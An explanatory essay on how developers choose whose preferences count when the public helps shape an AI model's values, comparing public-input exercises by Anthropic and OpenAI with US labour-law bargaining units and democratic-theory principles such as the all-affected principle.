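# Deciding whose preferences count when groups shape an AI system's values

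## The constituency question and the labour-law terms that bear on it

Companies that train AI models decide how those models should behave, and several have asked members of the public for their views. They first have to decide who the public is. It might be the people who use the model, the adults of one country, everyone the model's answers affect, or a narrower group with a special stake. A decision's constituency is the group of people whose preferences are to count in it, and the constituency question is how to choose them.

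Labour law has long dealt with a similar problem. Before employees can bargain together with an employer, somebody has to decide which employees belong together, who speaks for them and how far the resulting agreement reaches. In the United States, Congress, a federal agency and the courts have been working out answers since 1935. Those answers apply to AI only by analogy. Developers have run public-input exercises, and some writers have proposed bargaining with AI companies, but there is no known case of a developer bargaining over its model's values under rules like these.

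### How values enter a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The developer (the company that trains the model) then trains it further to favour some answers over others. People's values enter at this stage, mainly through ratings of answers and a written document.

The usual method for training a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as the leading way to steer a model with human judgments. In a typical version, the model produces two answers to the same request and a paid rater marks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a separate scoring function to predict the raters' choices, then uses it in place of the raters to train the model to produce answers that score well.

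A common way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equivalently, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 75% of raters prefer A, then a − b = ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero. The choice of raters therefore directly affects what the model learns. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), researchers had until then found raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or on platforms built for the purpose. Mechanical Turk and Upwork are marketplaces for paid tasks, so they supply people who are available for the work, whether or not those people have a stake in the result.

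The written route is a values document, which describes how the developer wants its model to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude, and the company treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude draws on it to write training material, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings do much the same job as human raters' verdicts, so whoever influences the constitution's wording also indirectly influences a large number of rankings.

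OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. It contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, and a larger set of defaults, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A default is what the model does when neither the user nor the deployer (the company that builds the model into a product or service) has asked for something else. For instance, the model avoids abusive language by default, but it will generally mock a user who asks it to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules stayed defaults when OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026.

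A values document describes how a developer wants its model to behave, but models sometimes fail to follow it. In tests OpenAI published in 2026, compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. A group that won a change to the text would therefore change the developer's aims and, less reliably, the model's behaviour.

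### Three questions that often run together

When a developer says that the public helped to shape its model's values, readers still need to know whose preferences counted, how the developer combined them, and whether it had to act on the result. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company could poll a representative sample of a whole country and then ignore the answers, or it could bind itself to the result of a vote among its own shareholders.

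The easiest of these to check is whether the result is binding. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes, and it again invited the public to say where they disagree with the October 2026 revision. This gives the public some influence, possibly a good deal, but OpenAI can still reject their suggestions.

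Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine a group's differing preferences into one decision. This is hard even with three people. Suppose one ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so pairwise majority voting produces no winner. Theorists have devised rules to handle such cases, but each rule starts from a list of people whose rankings are already known.

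The constituency question is whose preferences count. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls this the question of standing and puts it before two others, measurement (how to find out what each person thinks) and aggregation (how to combine the findings). Baum does not include a question about binding, presumably because he has in mind machines that would act directly on the combined view. He puts standing first because a process cannot choose its own first participants. A vote can enlarge the electorate, but only existing voters can take part in it. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum describes the problem as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote" and concludes that designers have to settle it before the process begins and cannot leave it to the AI.

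A developer who has a model learn from what people actually do must still choose whose preferences count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, shows that somebody has to pick the data, and so has to decide whether to include everyone's behaviour or leave out, say, people who are plainly unethical. Lawyers have run into the same difficulty. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must rely on values where rules and precedents don't settle a case, and then has to ask whose values those should be.

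Careful sampling does not solve the problem either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* begins with a "stakeholder population", the people whom a system will affect, and then considers how to choose a smaller group whose feedback would lead to roughly the same result as everyone's. There are good methods for the second step; the paper points to the selection of citizens' assemblies and to stratified sampling, in which the researcher draws separately from each part of a population. But somebody has to define the population before anyone can judge whether a sample represents it, and even a perfect sample of a model's users represents only those users.

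Baum gives an example in which the choice has physical consequences. A self-driving car needs a default driving style, since passengers will sometimes neglect to choose one. Driving faster suits the passengers, while driving slower saves energy and reduces pollution for everybody else. One study he cites found that energy use per mile differed by 13% depending on how the car's makers programmed it. If the car learns its default from its passengers, the people outside who breathe its pollution have no say in it.

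### A default for screening rental applicants

A similar case, closer to what AI assistants do every day, will serve to test the labour-law methods. All its details are invented.

A landlord with one flat and a dozen applicants pastes their forms into an AI assistant and asks for help in choosing. Neither the landlord nor the deployer has said how far the help should go, so the assistant follows its default. Under a fuller default, it ranks the applicants and recommends whom to turn down. Under a narrower one, it checks that the forms are complete, explains which criteria a landlord may lawfully apply, and leaves the ranking to the landlord. This example assumes that both defaults are legal.

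The people concerned live in a population of 1,000:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Landlords who are not tenants | 60 |
| Tenants who are not landlords | 560 |
| Both landlord and tenant | 40 |
| Neither | 340 |

There are thus 100 landlords and 600 tenants. These figures add up to 700, but the 40 people who let one home and rent another are counted twice, so 660 people are landlords, tenants or both.

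Landlords type the request, and a tenant may lose a flat because of the answer without having used the assistant or knowing that the landlord did. Applicants also have no place among those who instruct the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI does want its models to consider the circumstances of people affected by their work, but this gives applicants no say in what the default should be.

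Suppose the two defaults are put to a simple majority vote. All 60 people who are only landlords want the fuller help, all 560 who are only tenants want the narrower, and the 40 who are both and the 340 who are neither each split evenly. The fuller default wins by 80 votes to 20 if the constituency is the landlords, but loses by 750 to 250 if it is the whole population. Ratings would reverse in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fuller answer leads by ln 4, about 1.4, when raters are drawn evenly from the landlords, and trails by ln 3, about 1.1, when they are drawn evenly from all 1,000 people.

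A different voting rule would not settle the matter. If adopting the fuller default required a two-thirds majority, a vote among landlords would still adopt it and a vote of the whole population would still reject it. Letting everybody vote but giving more weight to those with more to lose seems reasonable, but the dispute would then be about the weights, and a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving a person out.

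### The order in which labour law proceeds

In collective bargaining, employees negotiate with their employer as a group through a representative, usually a trade union. They aim to reach an agreement, a written contract on pay, hours and working conditions that applies to the whole group. The *National Labor Relations Act*, first passed by the U.S. Congress in 1935, governs this process for most private employers in the United States. The National Labor Relations Board (the Board) administers the Act.

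A bargaining unit is the group of employees who choose one representative together and are covered by one agreement. Its boundaries can decide whether a union wins a vote. In a hypothetical bakery with 60 bakers and 40 delivery drivers, 45 of the bakers and 4 of the drivers want a union. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, the union wins 45 to 15 in a unit of bakers alone but loses 49 to 51 in a unit of the whole workforce.

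American law takes the matter in steps, each of which needs the one before it.

1. Eligibility comes first. The U.S. Congress left several kinds of worker outside the statute, among them farm labourers, domestic workers in private homes, independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor at the bakery has no vote wherever the boundary of the unit falls.
2. Next comes the unit. The Board decides in each case whether it should be the employer's whole workforce, a craft, a plant or some part of these. Its main test is community of interest, meaning the working conditions and concerns that make a group fit to bargain together.
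3. The employees in the unit then choose a representative. If a petition raises a genuine question about who represents them, the Board holds a secret ballot. The majority's choice becomes the exclusive representative, which speaks for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. Individuals may still take their own grievances to the employer, so long as the settlement is consistent with the agreement.
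4. Because dissenters cannot pick another representative for themselves, the one they have owes them something. The courts developed a duty of fair representation, under which a union must serve everyone in the unit without hostility, discrimination or arbitrariness.
5. Last is the level at which the agreement applies, a single firm or a whole industry. In the United States the choice of unit settles most of this, since the largest unit that the statute names is that of one employer. Some other countries have agreements that bind every company in an industry, including those that did not sign.

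The statute does let employees vote on the boundary itself in one case. The Board may not put professional employees, such as engineers, into a unit with other staff unless a majority of the professionals vote to join. Baum's point still holds, because Congress gave the professionals this vote and defined who counts as a professional.

Labour law also defines how far bargaining binds each side. Employer and union must meet at reasonable times, confer in good faith, and put any agreement in writing if either side asks, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. Once they have a contract, neither may end or change it without following set steps, beginning with 60 days' written notice to the other side.

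For the screening default, by contrast, no statute lists who is eligible to take part, and no outside agency decides whether landlords and tenants belong in one group or two. A developer that wants advice on the default decides both questions itself. It could consult only the people who use its assistant to let flats, and the 560 people who only rent would have no board to petition.

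## How developers' public-input exercises chose their participants

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described one public-input exercise in detail, from the choice of participants to the result. Anthropic's took place in 2023 and OpenAI's in 2025. OpenAI also paid ten outside teams in 2023 to try out their own methods. Each time, the people who ran or paid for the exercise decided who would count as the public, partly through practical decisions such as which survey company to hire.

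### Anthropic's sample of American adults

In 2023 Claude relied on a constitution written by Anthropic's employees. To see what people outside the company would write, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), they considered recruiting participants through social media advertisements, opinion pieces in the press or their own contacts. They also considered starting with associations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and having their members bring in others. After internal discussion, they chose a representative sample of US adults as a "reasonable and manageable first step". In the academic paper on the exercise, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) add that they chose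 the United States partly because several members of the team lived there and knew it well.

A survey company, PureSpectrum, found 1,002 people who together resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The company did not track race, so the team could not balance the sample by it. A sample that matches the population on the other four characteristics could still include too few Black Americans.

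The team also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, which produces text or images. It asked candidates which of several topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and which they had read news articles about in the past four months. The paper's main text suggests that either was enough, but under the screening questions in its appendix, people had to choose generative AI both times, so someone who used ChatGPT every day but hadn't recently read news about generative AI would have been excluded.

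The team used the screen because trial runs without it drew spam and confused submissions, including one about whether the reader was going on vacation. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, since about four in ten had not heard of it, and many more people will have heard of a product than have both read about it and discussed it recently. The sample therefore represented Americans who pay attention to AI better than Americans in general. In the invented rental example, a tenant who has never heard of AI assistants has a stake in the default but could not have taken part in this exercise.

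Those who passed the screen used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. People in the trial runs had not known what to write without examples, so the team supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. One of the 21 was "The AI should be obedient to the user." The team told participants in the instructions that the researchers would use the rules to direct their chatbot's behaviour.

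The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Polis sorted them into two groups by how they voted. The published figure gives these groups 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated 1,002 participants. This is probably because the figure shows the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and comments, according to a caption to Anthropic's version. The vote total probably comes from the raw data too. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, which would mean more than 1,100 people voted. With 1,002 voters, the average would be 38.

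CIP moderated the participants' statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and kept 275, about a quarter. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, as well as proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, which concerned who could use the product rather than the model's values.

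The team then ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when agreement is common in every opinion group. It took statements from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The team matched that number because it was unsure how well the training method would work with a text of a very different length. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

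This procedure favours statements that hardly anyone would oppose. Participants agreed on most of the statements they saw, but Huang and colleagues accept that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The final text left out statements that divided the two opinion groups, including a proposal to put the common good above individual preferences and one to put individual liberty above collective welfare. A rule requiring an assistant to rank rental applicants would probably have been left out too if landlords had formed one group and tenants the other, and the developer would then have had to set the default without the public's help.

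To see whether the public's constitution made a difference, Anthropic trained one small model on it and an otherwise identical model on the company's own constitution. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. On a broad knowledge test, the public's model scored 72.3% and the other 72.4%, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

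The researchers compared both models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The model trained on the American public's constitution matched the survey answers slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because that model more often declined to take a position on political questions. If so, the result is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial model, which wouldn't answer a survey as they would.

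The comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because the team had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so people outside the sample still influenced the result.

CIP called the exercise a success and hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. But Anthropic ran it as research, and the accounts from 2023 and 2024 are too old to show whether any of the participants' principles remain in the constitution it uses now.

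### OpenAI's grants and the case for smaller groups

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to influence AI. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly examined the company's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from members of six teams. Each team recruited its own participants, but OpenAI's terms narrowed the choice. Each test had to involve at least 500 people and use a method that could run online and be scaled up. OpenAI also defined a democratic process as one involving "a broadly representative group of people". Most teams responded with variations on Polis, in which a sample of the public votes on statements and a mathematical procedure finds those with wide support.

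Some teams instead recruited particular groups. Inclusive AI, a team at the University of Illinois, sought out people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South, who might barely appear in a general sample. Ubuntu-AI, at the University of Michigan, worked with African artists on an image-generating system that could credit and pay the artists whose work it drew on. Case Law for AI, a University of Washington team, asked people to choose between answers to specific requests, such as one from a tenant whose guest would not leave, rather than to state general principles. Legal experts pointed out details that might change the right answer, such as the state where the flat was, and an AI model then wrote variations of the case for people to judge.

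Moats and Ganguly object to the assumption that participants should be representative. They accept that a representative sample is a good start because it brings in people whom developers had ignored, but they argue that larger blocs can still outvote a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about five members in a sample of 500, too few to win a vote and hardly enough to show how far they disagree among themselves. A larger sample would show more of their disagreements, but the group would still have only 1% of the votes.

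People who distrust AI may be missing for another reason. Inclusive AI found that participants who trusted AI and those who didn't differed in their satisfaction with the process, which an AI chatbot partly moderated. OpenAI noted that people who were anxious about AI were perhaps less willing to join. Matching the population's age and income doesn't correct for this, and neither does a larger sample if the same people keep declining. Anthropic's screen probably had a similar effect, since it removed people who paid little attention to AI.

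Moats and Ganguly would prefer to bring participation "down to scale" by choosing a particular community and a particular use of AI, and asking people about their problems before asking them for rules. They tried this informally with some teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions, one of which used the sentence about the quick brown fox. The researchers suspected that such examples would be too Western for the pupils. A teacher said that this was no obstacle, though the group laughed when ChatGPT replaced the fox with Durga Puja, a festival celebrated in the city. One of the teachers worried that pupils might learn to predict their quizzes if ChatGPT gave teachers across the country similar questions.

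This focus group shows how people who know a task can raise a problem that the organisers had not thought of, and that a vote on ready-made statements might never have brought up. But one small group cannot show that the method works better in general. Even with a narrower task, the organisers still had to choose whom to consult. Moats and Ganguly asked teachers, not the pupils who would sit the quizzes, and the two groups might well disagree about how predictable a quiz should be.

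The results can also be hard to use, because a developer with one general model must decide what to do when teachers in Kolkata want one default and teachers elsewhere want another. Moats and Ganguly would avoid some of these conflicts by building smaller models for particular tasks, which the communities concerned could own a real share of. Ron Eglash, the professor who oversaw Ubuntu-AI, suggested to them that local discussions could feed into larger ones. That would preserve more of what each community said, although someone would still have to decide which communities to include.

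OpenAI did not have to follow the results of any of the ten experiments. Moats and Ganguly report that the company let the teams it funded work as they wished, but many of the teams had the impression that it was not very interested in the results. OpenAI did seem to involve members of the Case Law team in its later research, and it also asked people about specific answers in a larger exercise of its own.

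### OpenAI's readers of English in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement and "other criteria", which it does not name, biased the selection.

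Whether this group was suitable depends on whom it was meant to represent, and OpenAI gives more than one answer. It describes its mission as benefiting "all of humanity", but it also writes of reflecting the values of "all the people we serve". If the group was meant to represent humanity, Americans had roughly eight times their share of places, since they make up about 4% of the world's population. If it was meant to represent the people OpenAI serves, the right share depends on where its users live. Neither aim justifies leaving out people who cannot read English, since they can also use the company's models or be affected by them. About two-thirds of the participants were spread over 18 other countries, an average of fewer than 40 per country, which is too few to show much about what people in any one of those countries wanted.

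OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. It did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. Each request came with four possible answers. Three were written to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. Participants ranked the four answers and gave their reasons. They also scored OpenAI's criteria for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

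Judging specific answers has an advantage over voting on general principles, because a person who agrees that an assistant should be fair may still be surprised by an answer meant to be fair. However, participants could respond only to the situations OpenAI had chosen. They could consider a landlord's request for help with rental applicants, for example, only if the company had included it.

To compare the participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

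The 80% figure measures how often the model's ranking of answers agreed with participants' rankings, not how many people approved of the Model Spec. OpenAI seems to have compared the answers two at a time, in which case even a random ranking would have agreed with a participant about half the time. The ranking model had also been trained earlier on human preference data, so it might have favoured answers that people tend to like even where the Spec was vague, making the Spec look closer to public opinion than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, and that another model might interpret it differently.

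The company looked for possible changes to the Spec where the participants and the ranking model disagreed most. In one approach, an AI model proposed changes and checked whether they brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher sometimes noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group.

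OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec, so participants had the best chance of influencing defaults that users and deployers could override. Reviewers also considered risks that participants had not had to weigh. For example, someone might rank an erotic story highly as an answer to one adult's request without considering how a general rule allowing such stories would affect children's safety. Similarly, it might seem harmless for an assistant to rank a dozen rental applicants for one landlord, but if every landlord in a city used the same default, it could repeatedly shut out the same tenants.

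These are fair reasons not to turn rankings directly into rules. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it decided alone what the rankings meant. A participant who had objected to an answer could not say that the new rule failed to address the objection. The company says it was looking for preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements for later research. It suggests that future work might produce several sets of defaults for different perspectives, so that some groups would not have to agree. That would not help with the rental default if landlords could choose the set that suited them.

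In March 2026 OpenAI said that public feedback had changed the Model Spec, and it listed "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the sources of that feedback, along with feedback forms and published criticism. It is unclear how much such efforts contributed to the October 2026 revision. In its report on the revision, Newsroom America mentions no organised exercise with the public, only OpenAI's plan to keep improving the document as it learns from research, use and feedback.

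The table compares who could take part in each exercise with who could not, or was likely to be missing.

| Exercise | Participants | People left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography | Everyone outside the US; anyone under 18; adults who had not recently both read about generative AI and discussed it |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 people per test, mostly in representative samples | People who could not take part online; probably many who distrusted AI |
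| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | People who could not read English; residents of all other countries; anyone who failed the unnamed criteria |

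## What it means to be affected by a model's values

Whether Anthropic was wrong to consult only Americans, or OpenAI only readers of English, depends on who should have a say in how a model behaves. Political theorists have argued since the 1970s about who should have a say in decisions generally. They mostly have states in mind, but Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), report that several of them now extend to companies the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

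### A group cannot vote on its own membership

A democracy needs a rule about who may vote before it can hold its first vote. If another group votes on that rule, somebody has to decide who belongs to that group, and so on without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem, and Baum's puzzle about who gets to vote on who gets to vote is a version of it. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) remarks that a democracy with any boundary seemingly "cannot be democratic all the way down".

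*The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) illustrates the problem's practical consequences with the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on it, but Great Britain did not. An old-style Unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, but a referendum could not settle their disagreement because they disagreed about who should vote.

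In an influential early paper from 1983, Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem. Arrhenius replies that the regress starts only if people have to vote on who is affected, and that they could use argument and evidence instead. Similarly, a utilitarian, who wants to maximise well-being, does not define well-being by asking which definition would maximise it. This shows that the question can have a right answer without a prior vote, but somebody still has to apply that answer to doubtful cases. For a values document, the developer does this and has an interest in the result.

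### Three principles and their premises

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The idea goes back at least to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, but modern discussion usually starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in Latin America should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl thought that, given the principle, he had to ask whether the friend had a point.

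Miller finds two possible reasons for the principle. One is that people who take part in a decision are more likely to get an outcome that serves their interests. This depends on how the group decides, because a majority can admit a small minority and still outvote it every time, or even harden its position against the newcomers. The other is that it is illegitimate to impose a decision on people whose interests it affects without first giving them a chance to argue their case. This reason applies even to people who then lose the vote, but it depends on the assumption that having an interest at stake is enough to entitle someone to a hearing.

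The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a decision's rules. Dahl stated an early version in 1989, writing that voters should include all adults subject to an association's binding decisions. The principle assumes that people should be able to run their own lives. People who live under rules made by others risk being dominated, and a voice and a vote give them some protection. Theorists disagree about whether "bound" means having a legal duty to obey or facing force for disobeying. The two usually go together, but a fugitive beyond the reach of the police still has the legal duty.

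Under the affinity principle, the people entitled to a say are those who share a nationality, a society or a culture. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), sees no reason why such ties should entitle anyone to a vote. She thinks they matter as a sign that voting will work reasonably well, because people with such ties tend to trust and understand one another. According to Miller, this helps because people who feel solidarity are more willing to accept decisions they voted against and less willing to impose divisive ones on others. A developer that consulted one country at a time could use this argument to defend its choice.

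### The options decide who is affected

Miller raised a difficulty for the all-affected principle in 2009. Suppose group X must choose between a policy that harms group Y and one that leaves Y as it was. Y seems to be affected only if X picks the harmful policy, so nobody can tell whether Y should vote until the vote is over.

Arrhenius answers by comparing the possible outcomes with each other and ignoring how things stood before. He assigns the first policy a value of 10 to X and −10 to Y, and the second a value of 5 to X and 0 to Y. X therefore has 5 units at stake and Y has 10, whichever policy wins, so both groups should have a say. Likewise, in the rental example, the choice of default affects a tenant even if the developer picks the narrower default and nothing changes for her.

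This settles who is affected by a given list of options, but somebody also chose the list. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people have a stake in what goes on the agenda as well as in the final choice. He concluded that votes should go to "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda" (quoted in Angell 2020). That includes practically everyone in the world, and perhaps everyone in all possible future worlds. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) held that an ideal democracy might let everyone vote but would limit what they may vote about.

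Arrhenius thinks this goes too far. He would include only people with something at stake in the choice actually being made, or scale each person's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. Most people would then have little or no influence on most decisions.

His version would give a developer a list of manageable length, but whoever writes the options would still have power over who is on it. A tenant who never means to move has hardly anything at stake if the developer asks only whether its assistant should rank new applicants, but a great deal if it also asks whether the assistant should help landlords predict which current tenants will fall behind on the rent. Goodin was right that who is affected depends on the agenda, even though no developer could consult everyone in all possible worlds. Participants need some way to add their own options, which Anthropic's exercise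 allowed and OpenAI's did not.

### Whether a stake gives a right to decide

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Miller adds that job candidates do not sit on the committee that chooses between them, and that the employees of firms bidding for a government contract have no part in awarding it, although their livelihoods may depend on the result.

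Choosing a tenant is a lot like choosing an employee, so an applicant should not help decide which of the dozen gets the flat. But the default is a standing rule about how an assistant helps with thousands of such choices, which makes it more like a housing law. Tenants and landlords both vote for the legislators who write those laws, and few people would call them too biased to do so. The hiring cases are therefore only a weak reason to keep tenants out of a decision on the default.

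Miller's general view is that people with an interest at stake can demand that decision-makers give it due consideration. Sometimes they can also demand to be consulted and, in fewer cases still, to take part in the decision. OpenAI offers something like due consideration when it says its models should take account of the people their work affects. But a developer that never hears from those people has to guess what their interests are.

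Arrhenius thinks the hiring and marriage cases do not refute the all-affected principle, because people can have influence without having a vote. In the marriage case, the woman has a veto, and her suitors can try to influence her with flowers and poems, which she is free to ignore. Miller objects that a job candidate who presents her credentials to a committee is not taking part in its decision, so "influence" is now being used in a different sense. The objection is fair. Unless a theory also specifies how much influence each kind of stake deserves, a developer could claim to satisfy the principle by offering a feedback form. Arrhenius acknowledges that theorists have not yet worked this out.

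He does rule out some effects altogether. Someone disgusted by what other people read in private gets no power over their reading, however strong the disgust. By the same reasoning, disliking that other adults ask a model for erotic stories does not by itself give a person a claim to decide whether the model writes them.

### Giving more say to those with more at stake

Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* (2020) that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her. They reject a proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions as they like. Under that proposal, a person with a lot at stake in every decision would have no more power overall than a person with little at stake in any.

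With such weights, the fuller rental default wins only if a landlord's vote counts more than about 9.3 times as much as a tenant's. The 40 people who are both landlord and tenant split evenly, as do the 340 who are neither, so each group cancels out as long as all its members have the same weight. The remaining 60 landlords want the fuller help and the remaining 560 tenants want the narrower help, and 560 / 60 is about 9.3.

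Landlords might claim a large stake in the model's default, since a bad tenant can cost them months of rent. But a landlord who wants applicants ranked can get a ranking by typing one more sentence, so the default mostly affects whether he has to ask, while applicants cannot change the setting. Because landlords can override the default, tenants who won the vote for a narrower one would be protected only from landlords who don't bother to ask.

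Measuring people's stakes in a decision is harder than weighting their votes by those stakes. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), warns that people who are asked how much they have at stake will exaggerate to gain votes. He would rather give everyone one vote, which he thinks is fair if a body decides so many different matters that people's stakes roughly balance out. A parliament may meet this condition, but a school board or water board may not, since some voters have more at stake in nearly everything it does.

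A poll on the screening default alone would resemble the water board. A vote on a whole values document would be closer to the parliament, because the document covers medical advice, politics, fiction, privacy and much else. Even then, stakes might not balance out for someone who rarely uses a model but whose landlord, employer and bank all use one to assess her. *Having enough of a say* (2025) describes a less demanding standard, under which political inequality is objectionable when some people do not have enough of a say. A developer could apply this standard without measuring anyone's stake exactly, though it would have to decide how much say is enough.

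### A new constituency for every issue

Different decisions affect different people, so the all-affected principle seems to require a new set of voters each time. Dahl noticed that people in one city might share an interest in its schools but not in its zoning rules, so some of them would get a vote on one but not the other. Whelan thought this unworkable, because somebody would have to draw up a new electorate before each decision.

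Miller's deeper objection is that people can have equal influence only over a series of decisions, in which most of them will sometimes win, because in a single vote the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. This requires a stable membership and interests that overlap enough to prevent the same majority from winning every time. In the rental example, 60 landlords would lose to 560 tenants in any vote confined to letting. If the same population settled many defaults together, landlords could win on other matters, or give way on screening in return for something they cared about more.

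Arrhenius answers that the all-affected principle is an ideal for judging institutions and need not be a procedure for running them. A society can come closer to it by giving local matters to local bodies and wider matters to wider ones. Many places already do this, sometimes to excess. According to Fung and Gray, Dahl counted 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York metropolitan region. Goodin now favours a few fixed tiers. He argues that people once had good reason to vote with their neighbours, because they dealt with them more often, more deeply, more certainly and on more matters than with anyone else. Distant people now affect one another in the same ways, so he would add higher tiers for matters that cross borders and leave other matters where they are.

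Fixed tiers would suit a developer better than a new constituency for each default, but some conflicts would remain because one model has to follow the whole values document at once. Suppose landlords and tenants decided how the model treats rental applications, while journalists and public figures decided how it describes real people. Both groups would be making rules about personal information, and those rules might conflict. The developer would then have to reconcile them, and would regain much of the power it had given away.

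### Whom a values document binds

The all-subjected principle looks narrower than the all-affected principle, but it is similarly hard to limit. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for some offences, including terrorism and counterfeiting their currency, so Goodin concludes that a great many foreigners should vote on those laws. Arrhenius goes further, arguing that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted there, so in a sense those laws already bind everyone in the world. Miller replies that only rules that really shape a person's life count. This is sensible, but it makes subjection depend on how much the rules affect someone. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, therefore suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

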